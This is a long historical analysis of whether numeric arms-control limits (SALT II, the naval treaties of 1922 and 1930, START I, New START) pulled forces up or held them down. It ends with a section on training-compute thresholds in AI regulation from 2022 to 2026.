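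American forecasts of the Soviet force were much too high. The 1974 intelligence estimate projected about 7,000 to 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but the actual number was below that range. In 1981–82, analysts assumed that Moscow would ignore SALT II and predicted about 10,000 by 1988. The Soviet Union had about 6,500 that year. Defenders of the limits had argued since Vladivostok that the Soviet Union would build far more without them, and these errors suggest that they overestimated how much it would have built.

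Podvig found one provision that may have changed Soviet plans, the freeze on the number of warheads on existing missiles. Before the treaty, Soviet designers had considered putting as many as 38 warheads on the SS-18 and 18 on the SS-19. With 38 each, the 308 heavy missiles alone could have carried 11,704 warheads. Podvig doubts that the treaty was the only reason this didn't happen, because Moscow may have dropped the idea as impractical. He is also cautious about crediting the treaty with stopping the SS-16, a mobile missile that it banned. The Soviet Union had planned to deploy about 260 of them by 1985 but was already dissatisfied with the design.

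### Poseidon, Trident and the limit of 1,200

The United States stayed below the limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs, with 550 in 1979 and 550 at the start of 1986. Reagan wanted 100 MX missiles, but in the summer of 1985 Congress restricted him to 50, all in silos that already held Minuteman IIIs, so each MX would replace a missile that already counted toward the limit.

In his May 1986 statement, Reagan complained that SALT II had "codified major arms buildups", and his first example was the sublimit of 820. The treaty did permit such a buildup, but the United States stayed 270 below the sublimit for seven years, even under Reagan, who wanted more land-based missiles and was allowed to add them. This is strong evidence that the sublimit did not become an American target.

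Submarines accounted for all the growth in American MIRVed missiles. The United States had 1,046 such missiles in 1979. Six new Ohio-class submarines with 24 Trident missiles each added 144, for a total of 1,190 in mid-1985. Some older Poseidon submarines also switched to Trident missiles but kept the same number of tubes.

The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported in May that the seventh Ohio-class boat, the *Alaska*, was due to begin sea trials that September and that its missiles would bring the total to 1,214. Reagan's advisers disagreed about how to respond, and many officials wanted to put a Poseidon submarine in dry dock, taking it out of service without destroying its launchers. On 10 June Reagan chose instead to dismantle one, the *Sam Rayburn*. Removing its 16 missiles left 1,198, two below the limit. Arkin and colleagues list the same total for early 1986: 550 Minuteman IIIs, 288 Poseidons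 and 360 Tridents.

Reagan later insisted that he had dismantled the submarine to give the Soviet Union more time to change its behaviour, not to comply with "a flawed and unratified treaty". Whatever his reason, the limit determined how many missiles he had to remove and when. This is the clearest case of a SALT II limit making the United States give up weapons it could have kept, though it involved only 16 missiles.

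The same problem came up in May 1986, when the eighth Ohio-class boat, the *Nevada*, was about to begin sea trials. Reagan retired two more Poseidon submarines, this time because their reactor cores were exhausted rather than because of the limit. He said he would have refuelled and kept them if that had been worth the money. Adding 24 missiles and removing 32 left the United States with 1,190 MIRVed missiles, ten below the ceiling, as its policy of observing SALT was about to end.

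The Soviet Union had more room under this limit. In June 1979 it had 752 MIRVed missiles. By early 1986 it had 1,154, made up of 818 ICBMs and 336 missiles on submarines, including some on boats still in trials. Reagan said in May that the Soviet force was "within a few launchers" of the limit. By the yearbook's count it was 46 short, or two to three submarines' worth of missiles.

### The 131st bomber

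The combined limit of 1,320 allowed a side with the full 1,200 MIRVed missiles to have 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The US Air Force had three such bombers in 1979. By December 1984 it had equipped five wings of B-52Gs with the missiles, and it then began equipping four wings of B-52Hs.

Arkin and colleagues expected the limit to become a problem with the 120th bomber, in the autumn of 1986. Retiring the two Poseidon submarines made room for slightly more bombers. With 1,190 missiles, the United States would exceed the combined limit of 1,320 at the 131st bomber.

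Reagan said in his May statement that the United States would remain "technically in observance" until it equipped the 131st B-52 near the end of the year, and would then continue without dismantling anything to compensate. The country passed the limit of 1,320 in November and kept going, so that number was evidently not the programme's goal. The limit had not slowed the programme before then either, since the Air Force could convert bombers as fast as it had planned.

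Reagan replaced the SALT limits with a pledge that, if the Soviet threat did not change significantly, the United States would deploy no more delivery vehicles and no more ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. A White House official told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that SALT II would "no longer be a benchmark". The pledge allowed more American delivery vehicles than the treaty had, because the Soviet Union had about 2,500 and the treaty limit was 2,250.

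### The cut that never happened

The Soviet Union never made the cut from 2,504 delivery vehicles to 2,250 that the treaty required by the end of 1981. According to Dombey, this was because the United States had not ratified the treaty, but the Soviet Union retired old weapons as it added new ones to stay within 2,504. The promises of 1980 and 1982 had therefore turned the required cut into a freeze at the 1979 level.

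Even the Soviet total was in dispute. The compliance report that Gertz described put it at between 2,522 and 2,544, while a Soviet negotiator had written in August 1985 that it had never exceeded 2,504. (Gertz's article calls the report's figures warheads, but 2,504 was the number of delivery vehicles.) Some of the disagreement probably involved bombers. Moscow said it had converted 15 old Bisons into tankers, and Washington refused to accept this because nobody could verify the conversion from the outside. The yearbook's tables add up to between 2,494 and 2,519, including 39 old missiles on diesel submarines that the treaty did not count. By any of these counts, the Soviet Union was close to its 1979 level and about 250 above the treaty's limit.

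Podvig's table also shows that from 1980 to 1984 about 100 SS-11s stood in their silos without warheads. He does not explain why, but under SALT the launcher of an unarmed missile still counted, and the Soviet Union could dismantle it to make room for a new one. In April 1985 the Soviet side told American officials that it was removing 20 SS-11s and deploying 18 SS-25s. Podvig lists 80 unarmed SS-11s still in silos that year, so Moscow was apparently trading in launchers that had been useless as weapons for several years. If so, the ceiling gave it a reason to keep old launchers that it might otherwise have scrapped, which kept up its launcher count but not its striking power.

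By contrast, the American total fell. In early 1986 the United States had 1,017 ICBMs, 648 submarine missiles and 263 B-52s in service, or 1,928 delivery vehicles. The treaty also counted stored bombers, so the official total was higher, but Dombey confirms it was within the limits.

| Limit | US, June 1979 | US, 1986 | Soviet Union, June 1979 | Soviet Union, early 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,250 delivery vehicles | 2,283 | 1,928 in service | 2,504 | about 2,500 |
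| 1,320 MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers | 1,049 | passed in November | 752 | about 1,190 |
| 1,200 MIRVed missiles | 1,046 | 1,190 after May | 752 | about 1,150 |
| 820 MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 550 | 608 | 818 |

The American plan of 1974 was a much better guide than the Vladivostok ceiling to how many delivery vehicles the United States would have in service. The force was about 470 below the ceiling of 2,400, which Ford had felt obliged to keep up to, and within 50 of the 1,976 that Kissinger had expected from the existing programme.

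### More warheads on the same launchers

The number of warheads rose while launcher totals stayed level or fell. Warheads on land-based missiles can be counted the same way for both countries, by multiplying the number of missiles of each type in service by the usual number of warheads on that type. Podvig's table leaves out the oldest Soviet missiles, which mainly affects the 1974 count.

| Land-based force | 1974 | 1979 | 1986 |
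|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in service | 1,166 | 1,266 | 1,398 |
| Soviet warheads | about 1,240 | about 5,000 | about 6,450 |
| US missiles in service | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,017 |
| US warheads | at most 2,154 | 2,154 | 2,117 |

The average Soviet missile carried about one warhead in 1974, four in 1979 and between four and five in 1986. Most of the increase came before the Soviet Union signed SALT II, as it replaced SS-9s and SS-11s with missiles that carried four, six or eight warheads. After 1979 it put MIRVed missiles into the last 210 rebuilt silos and replaced the eight-warhead version of the SS-18 with one that carried ten, the maximum the treaty allowed.

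The United States had already put MIRVs on its land-based missiles, so its growth came at sea and in the air. In 1979 it had 496 MIRVed submarine missiles with about ten warheads each, nearly 5,000 in all. In early 1986 it had 648, carrying about 5,760 warheads, even though each Trident missile had only eight. Converting B-52s to carry cruise missiles added many more, since each bomber could carry 20 and still count once.

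The sources for total strategic arsenals, including bombs, counted warheads differently. In December 1980 the British defence secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that the United States had about 9,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 8,500, assuming each missile carried the largest load known for its type (Hansard, 1980). For 1986 Dombey gave the United States about 10,500 and the Soviet Union slightly fewer. She left out submarines under repair and bombers in maintenance, so the growth since 1980 was probably larger than the difference between these figures. By her count each side had added about 2,000 warheads since 1982.

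Only a rough comparison is possible for the mid-1970s. President Reagan told congressional leaders in 1986 that Soviet strategic weapons had quadrupled since 1972, which implies about 2,500 in 1972 (Reagan, 1986). The Soviet Union had only ten MIRVed ICBMs in service in 1974, so its total cannot have been much higher by then. American missiles alone may have carried about 7,000 warheads in 1974, if all the planned Minuteman IIIs and Poseidons were in place. The Soviet Union therefore went from about a third or less of the American number in 1974 to near equality in 1986, while limits on launchers were in effect or under negotiation.

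Reagan gave two different figures for the number of Soviet ballistic missile warheads when the treaty was signed. In May 1986 he said about 7,000, rising to over 9,000. In an August letter he said about 5,000, which made the increase a "near doubling". The May figure is more plausible, because Soviet land-based missiles alone carried about 5,000 warheads in 1979, and the 950 submarine missiles would bring the total to at least 6,200. The August figure therefore exaggerates how much of the build-up happened under SALT II.

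By September 1986, American intelligence agencies thought the limits were doing little to restrain Soviet warheads. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked them to estimate Soviet forces without SALT. The National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Strategic Forces in the 1990s in a No-SALT Environment* (1986) estimated that the Soviet Union had about 10,000 strategic weapons and would probably have about 12,000 by 1990 within the treaty's sublimits, or between 12,000 and 14,000 without any limits. The agencies concluded that there might be "little appreciable difference" in the totals. This finding suited the administration, which had just decided to leave SALT, but the assessment was secret and the State Department's intelligence office took part in it.

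US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet arsenal to be much larger without the SALT limits only if Moscow made a deliberate effort to expand it. In that case, Moscow could have 16,000 to 20,000 weapons by 1996, compared with 14,000 to 15,000 within the limits. It would probably exceed the MIRV sublimits in 1987 or 1988 by keeping old missiles as it deployed new ones. The National Intelligence Council thought a total near 20,000 unlikely because of the cost. Even the expansion that SALT allowed would require a substantial increase in Soviet spending, and going much further would take resources from the industrial modernisation that the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made central to his economic plans.

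## Did the limits cause the building? Later judgments and other treaties

By 1986 American intelligence agencies expected the SALT limits to make little difference to the size of the Soviet arsenal. Officials, strategists and historians have given three main answers to the wider question of how treaty limits affect the size of arsenals. The limits may have led governments to build more weapons than they otherwise would have, recorded what both sides already meant to build, or kept them from building more. Each answer implies something different about what a government planned before the limit was set and what it did once the limit lapsed.

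| Explanation | Plans before the limit | While the limit holds | After it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit pulled forces up | Below the number | Governments raise their plans and cite the number | Growth slows, because the goal has gone |
| The limit recorded plans | Close to the number | Forces follow the old plan | Little changes |
| The limit stopped a larger force | Above the number | Governments give up usable weapons to stay under it | Forces rise |

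The SALT record has some evidence for every explanation in the table. Ford's statements in 1974 fit the first explanation, although the American force later shrank well below the ceiling he was defending. The Soviet MIRVed ICBM force apparently followed an older plan, and Reagan dismantled a Poseidon submarine when the limit of 1,200 left no room for it. Because of these differences, it is better to judge each limit separately than to give a single verdict on the whole treaty.

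### Negotiations as a cause of building

In "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (Foreign Affairs, winter 1985–86), Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of arms control in the early 1960s, wrote that the negotiations often seemed to be "driving the arms race". In his view, negotiators had stopped asking what kind of weapons each side should have and begun asking how many, so each government felt it had to match the other's capabilities "whether we like them or not". Michael Krepon quotes the essay at length in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

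Schelling preferred weapons that could survive an attack but could not disarm the other side. By that standard, an extra submarine missile might make both countries safer and an extra missile in a vulnerable silo might make both less safe, even though the two count the same under a treaty. Krepon mostly agreed but thought the numbers still showed whether countries were heading in a safer direction.

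Schelling's account of matching fits what Ford's officials said about parity in 1974. But Schelling was giving an impression, and the passages Krepon quotes include no example of a weapon that a government built to reach a number.

Herbert Scoville, a former senior CIA official, had made a more detailed case before SALT II existed. Scoville (1977), in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control*, wrote that the Vladivostok limit on MIRVed missiles "only served as an authorization" for the Soviet programme. This is the weaker claim, that the ceiling permitted the buildup. He blamed the bargaining more than the ceiling. The United States had justified MIRVs as a way through Soviet missile defences. When the ABM Treaty restricted those defences, the Pentagon justified MIRVs as bargaining chips that would persuade Moscow to accept a ban. Once the Americans had deployed theirs in large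 numbers, Moscow would not give up its own, and the two sides agreed to a limit of 1,320 each.

Scoville's most striking figures come from a different treaty. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. According to Scoville, the United States conducted 15 such tests in the 20 months before the ban, compared with three in the previous three years, so the annual rate rose from one to nine. Weapons developers also cited the coming ban to get extra money from Congress. This limit clearly increased the testing it covered, but it did so because its delayed start gave both countries a reason to hurry, whereas the ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles did not.

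*Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987), a study commissioned by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, checked common claims about arms control against case histories. One was that agreements lull the United States into spending less on defence, but the cases showed "quite the contrary", according to the notice in Foreign Affairs.

That finding does not settle whether ceilings become targets, because presidents also backed more weapons to win support for agreements. Scoville reported that Nixon had endorsed a faster Trident programme to get the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve the 1972 agreements. Kennedy had done something similar in 1963 with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all but underground tests. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, telling the Senate that the treaty could increase American nuclear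 superiority because the United States was better at testing underground. McNamara also privately urged the West German chancellor to keep expanding his country's forces. Carter's larger defence plan of December 1979 was a similar case. A president would have needed the same votes for a treaty with a ceiling of 1,800, so higher spending after an agreement is weak evidence about the effect of its numbers.

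Scoville proposed reversing the order, so that one government would first stop a programme, the other side would respond with some restraint of its own, and a treaty would then make both permanent. He cited Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, two months before the 1963 treaty, and Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme, three years before an international ban. But these were easier cases than the MIRV, because the United States could still test underground, and biological weapons had little military value for a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

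### Limits that recorded plans, and limits that held

Some critics complained that the talks achieved nothing. *Superpower Arms Control Talks*, an assessment from the Bangladesh Institute of International and Strategic Studies, reports the view that the negotiations merely legitimised "the stapling together of the defence programmes" of the two sides. Kissinger made a related point in his own defence in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* (1983), writing that the Pentagon had chosen the American forces long before anyone thought of arms control.

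Scoville applied the same reasoning to the Soviet Union. He noted that it had built up to about 1,600 ICBMs, "apparently the limit of their desires", about a year before it agreed to freeze them. If so, the 1972 freeze on Soviet silos formalized a decision Moscow had already made.

Soviet submarine missiles are harder to classify. By 1979 the Soviet Union had reached its full allowance of 950, while its ICBM launchers had fallen from about 1,618 to 1,398, roughly the exchange that the 1972 protocol required. The retirements suggest a cap rather than a target, because Moscow had to give up a missile for each new tube, although the ones it gave up were old.

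Defenders of SALT usually had the other side's forces in mind. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) traces the talks to a fear in the late 1960s that Soviet missile numbers would soon overtake American ones. Commander Freeland Carde of the US Navy, who reviewed the record at the Army War College, similarly concluded in *Counterforce Deadlock* (1984) that a desire to cap the other side's forces had motivated the talks.

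Supporters could point out that Moscow was retiring old weapons to stay under the total. Even the Reagan administration acknowledged this, according to The New Republic's *Why to Comply* (1985). The article argued that Reagan could get a one-sided Soviet reduction just by ratifying the treaty, since American forces were already far below 2,250. This is the best argument that a limit stopped something, though some of the launchers Moscow dismantled held unarmed missiles.

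### Did launcher limits push effort elsewhere?

The dates of the MIRV programmes do not fit the other criticism of SALT, that capping launchers shifted effort to warheads, accuracy and cruise missiles.

According to Scoville, MIRVs were still being designed when American officials began preparing for SALT in 1968, and the United States had already stopped adding missiles and bombers. *Negotiating Primacy*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports that the United States began deploying MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarine missiles in 1971. Soviet designers had begun work on their own MIRVed missiles by 1970. Both programmes began before the freeze of May 1972, so the freeze cannot have started them.

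Effort did move from launchers to warheads, but cost was the reason. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defence secretary, wrote in a 1985 essay that MIRVs provided more warheads that could survive an attack, and a hedge against Soviet defences, without "a costly expansion of our missile forces", which many members of Congress would have opposed. Krepon quotes the essay in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He names two main causes of the American programme: the Soviet build-up, and the decision to aim at Soviet weapons, which required many accurate warheads.

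The treaty left MIRVs out because the two governments wanted them. Krepon argues that a ban on flight tests was feasible without inspectors, as the arms control agency's advisory committee had told Nixon. Reconnaissance officials had tried and failed to write a workable definition of a MIRV test in 1969, and they would have disagreed. Politics was probably a greater obstacle than verification. According to Miller's *Politics over Promise* (1984), Laird and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed a ban, and Nixon and Kissinger thought winning their support was not worth what it would take. The Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, recalled Kissinger joking that Moscow was very smart to suggest banning something the Americans had and it did not.

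Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of "a MIRVed world" more carefully. Krepon argues in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that Kissinger had understood them perfectly well. Kissinger had written to Nixon in July 1970 that land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union also had MIRVs.

The launcher limit did affect the consequences of MIRVs because, as Schelling recognised, it held down the number of targets while warheads multiplied. The Soviet Union had a little over one ICBM warhead for each American ICBM launcher in 1974, nearly five in 1979 and more than six in 1986. These ratios exaggerate the danger, since Soviet missiles had trouble achieving the accuracy needed to destroy silos, and the United States had no plans to dig more silos anyway. But they help explain why fear of a surprise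 attack grew even though the limit held.

The accusation that limits caused the building fits cruise missiles much better. The United States had not had a strategic cruise missile programme since the mid-1950s. Scoville wrote that Laird started work on a submarine-launched version immediately after the Moscow summit of 1972, because the Interim Agreement did not ban it. Kissinger supported the programme as a bargaining chip and later professed surprise that the Pentagon would "fall in love" with the weapon. Scoville opposed the programme, and better engines and guidance would have made cruise missiles attractive in the 1970s under any treaty. Still, the timing and the reason he gives suggest that the gap in the agreement prompted the programme.

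Nuclear testing after 1963 is a similar case. Both countries had tested underground before the Limited Test Ban Treaty and continued to do so afterwards, with a faster overall rate of testing. The treaty reduced fallout, which was valuable in itself, but did not slow weapons development.

Some historians think the shift into technology was part of the American plan. John Maurer distinguishes "cooperative arms controllers", who wanted limits on anything that threatened mutual vulnerability, from "competitive" ones such as Laird, who wanted to keep American leads as far as possible. In this interpretation, which *Negotiating Primacy* extends to the 1980s, Washington used the talks to restrict Soviet advantages in numbers while leaving its own advantages in technology unrestricted. Washington had reason to seek limits on large land-based missiles, which would hurt Moscow more. By American estimates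 for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, while the United States had 24 per cent on ICBMs and 50 per cent on submarines.

Cameron adds that improvements to American forces reassured allies and persuaded some hawks at home to accept the treaties. If these historians are right, the growth outside the limits in the 1970s was not a failure of negotiation for the officials who wanted it, and SALT can't be credited with a general effort at restraint, because the participants were not making one.

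### The navies between the wars

The clearest example of a ceiling that became a target comes from an earlier arms treaty. In Washington in 1922, the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and less for France and Italy. They scrapped many ships to meet these limits, and the United States gave up most of the battleships it was building.

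The treaty also capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at eight inches, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. Few existing cruisers came close to that size. The leading navies soon began building ships at or near both maximums, which naval officers called "treaty cruisers". Competition moved from battleships to this smaller class, and the limits became the standard design, though American admirals would probably have wanted large cruisers for the Pacific in any case.

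In London in 1930, the three largest naval powers agreed on quotas for smaller ships too. Japan could have 12 heavy cruisers and had already built or started all 12, so the limit matched its existing programme. The United States could have 18 but had only two in service when it signed. American presidents and Congresses had been content to save money, and the navy remained below its treaty strength for more than a decade.

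That changed in 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt put $238 million of public-works money into 32 new warships. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which set the size of the fleet at the limits of the Washington and London treaties. The act authorised ships and left funding to later votes, but it made the treaty limits the legal goal of American shipbuilding.

The U.S. Navy designed the aircraft carrier *Wasp* to use up its remaining treaty tonnage, although it had already concluded that larger carriers were better. The United States was allowed 135,000 tons of carriers, and its earlier ships and two new 20,000-ton carriers left a little under 15,000 tons.

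The treaty was one of several causes. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, unemployment made shipyard jobs attractive, and the navy would have asked for more ships without any treaty. The limit gave the navy's supporters a respectable target that Congress could defend as compliance with an arms agreement. That argument had been available since 1922, but for twelve years it was not enough to get the fleet built up to the limit. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in 1938 Congress authorised a fleet about 20 per cent larger.

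### START I and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, set limits below both sides' existing forces, so no official could cite the treaty as a reason to build up to its limits. Each side could have 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. In September 1990 the United States had declared 2,246 delivery vehicles and 10,563 warheads, and the Soviet Union 2,500 and 10,271.

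The United States and Russia both made the cuts START I required. At the deadline in December 2001, the United States declared about 1,240 delivery vehicles and 5,950 warheads, and Russia declared about 1,140 and 5,520. The end of the Cold War would have reduced both arsenals anyway, so the cuts cannot all be credited to the treaty.

Even a limit below existing forces can become a floor. In the late 1990s Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to cut its bombers, Trident submarines and ICBMs below listed numbers until a follow-on treaty, START II, came into effect. Legislators did not want to give away weapons that the United States might trade in the next treaty. START II never came into effect, and Congress lifted the ban at the end of 2001. Schlesinger had used the same reasoning in 1974 when he suggested that Ford promise not to reduce unilaterally.

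The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). The two governments exchanged counts twice a year. The table gives the counts from the first exchange, in February 2011, and from the last in which both took part, in September 2022.

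| Limit | US, 2011 | US, 2022 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 882 | 659 | 521 | 540 |
| 1,550 deployed warheads | 1,800 | 1,420 | 1,537 | 1,549 |
| 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 759 |

Russia was 179 deployed missiles and bombers below the limit in 2011 and still 160 below it in 2022, even though it was replacing old Soviet missiles throughout that time and took parity with the United States very seriously. This was most likely because it had limited money and factory capacity and could match the American warhead count with fewer missiles.

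Russia finished one warhead below the ceiling of 1,550, but it had declared 1,796 in September 2016, before the limits took effect, and had cut that to 1,444 by the February 2018 deadline. A government that wanted only to reach 1,550 would not have exceeded it by 246 first, so the limit was holding Russia's warhead count down.

The United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit, partly by keeping 50 empty Minuteman silos in working order. As with the unarmed Soviet SS-11s of the 1980s, the limit gave a government a reason to keep launchers it was not using. The limits on deployed weapons had no such effect, and the United States was 41 below the one on missiles and bombers and 130 below the one on warheads.

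### Since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says Washington never replied, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor.

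The expiry should help separate the explanations, since the third one predicts that forces will now rise. The US Air Force quickly announced that it could add warheads to its missiles if ordered. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* lists what the United States could restore: its 400 Minuteman IIIs carry one warhead each but could carry more, 30 of its 76 B-52s have only conventional weapons, and each Ohio-class submarine has four of its 24 missile tubes disabled. Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reports that the Air Force test-launched a Minuteman III with two unarmed re-entry vehicles on 3 March.

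These steps show that the United States can go higher, and the disabled tubes and converted bombers show that the treaty was keeping weapons out of service. But the steps are not yet a build-up. The Air Force was describing what it could do if ordered, and a single test of a missile that has carried several warheads before is weak evidence of a decision to go higher. Moscow had said it would stay within the old warhead limits.

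Talks have barely begun. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the absence of any treaty extremely dangerous and said that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals, a point Brezhnev had conceded at Vladivostok. On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

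### When a limit pulls forces up

Comparing these cases suggests some conditions under which a ceiling becomes a target. The inference is tentative because it rests on a handful of limits, most of them between the same two rivals.

| Limit | Room to grow | Programme and money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1922–1932 | Yes | No | Stayed below |
| US Navy, from 1933 | Yes | Yes | Built towards the limit, and cited it |
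| US delivery vehicles after Vladivostok | Yes | No | Fell further below |
| US MIRVed ICBMs under SALT II | Yes | Partly | Stayed 270 below |
| Soviet MIRVed ICBMs under SALT II | Yes | Yes | Filled it, probably on an older plan |
| Both sides under START I | No | Not relevant | Cut |
| Russian missiles and bombers under New START | Yes | Partly | Stayed 160 below |

Almost by definition, a ceiling can become a target only if it leaves headroom, since a government cannot build up to a number it has already passed. But headroom is not enough, because five of the six limits that had it either stayed unfilled or filled up for reasons that probably came before the limit.

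Money and a ready programme seem to matter most. The US Navy had the same treaty and admirals before and after 1933, but afterwards it also had a president and a Congress willing to pay, persuaded by a threat and an unemployment crisis. In 1974 Ford had the argument for keeping the force up to the ceiling but no programme that would have filled it, and the force shrank. A limit therefore seems to help a willing government justify the size of its force more than it creates the will to build.

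Rivalry over equality was present in all of these cases, so they cannot show what happens without it. The better evidence that it mattered is still that the Ford administration cared about matching Soviet launchers, which the accord counted, but not Soviet throw weight.

Limits can become targets whether they are equal or unequal. Equal limits on unequal forces create headroom for the smaller side, as they did for American launchers and Soviet MIRVs at Vladivostok. But the U.S. Navy's target in 1934 came from a treaty with unequal quotas. Congress wanted everything the country was entitled to, which included equality with Britain and a lead over Japan. Unequal quotas can also weaken support for a treaty. Many Japanese officers regarded their smaller quota as a humiliation and pressed to leave.

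Leaders may find it hard to lower a number once they have agreed on it. Miller reports a private Soviet claim that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" for the Vladivostok figures and could not easily abandon them. Such reluctance would keep an overly high ceiling in place, even if the ceiling did not cause anyone to build more weapons.

The conditions would all apply to a three-way treaty with China that used the old American and Russian numbers. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), and China's arsenal is growing quickly. A common limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would be about two and a half times its entire stockpile. China would have headroom, a programme, money and a rival to match. It might build that many warheads without a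 treaty, in which case a limit could still be a useful cap. But if Chinese planners intended to stop at, say, 1,000, a ceiling of 1,550 would give them a reason to reconsider.

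## Numeric thresholds in AI rules and chip export controls, 2022–2026

SALT negotiators counted launchers largely because satellites could detect them. AI regulators have settled on training compute for a similar reason. Developers can calculate it in advance, although it is a weak indicator of what the finished model can do. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations such as adding or multiplying decimal numbers.

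### What training compute measures

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, to reach 10^25 FLOP. The paper estimates that the computing would cost about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, using optimistic assumptions about rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

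Companies estimate the compute for a large training run before they start, because they have to reserve and budget for the chips. A regulator can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the model from theft, while test scores arrive too late for that. Compute is also hard to cut without making the model worse, whereas a company can adjust a model to score lower on a particular benchmark. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups.

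Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the figure, because companies that rent out chips can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. But the laws now in force rely on developers to report their own figures, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider that could contradict its report. Training runs also have no equivalent of satellite photographs of missile silos.

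### The thresholds in law

In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they secured the model and share the results of "red-teaming" tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

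The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were making.

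According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes the assumption in the Act's recitals that developers will know in advance because training takes so much planning. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

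The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The amendment did not change the compute threshold, which is still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July (European Commission, *Article 51*).

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue face the most extensive duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Those that pass only the compute threshold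 publish a shorter report, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law also covers models still in training (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*).

New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Legislators originally required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A fixed dollar threshold would have exempted ever larger models, because the computing that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 dropped the cost test. They also replaced compute with revenue in the definition of a "large frontier developer",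 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notifying the government, reporting security measures, sharing test results | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |
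| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million revenue for the fullest duties | Published safety framework, catastrophic-risk assessments, transparency reports | In force since January 2026 |
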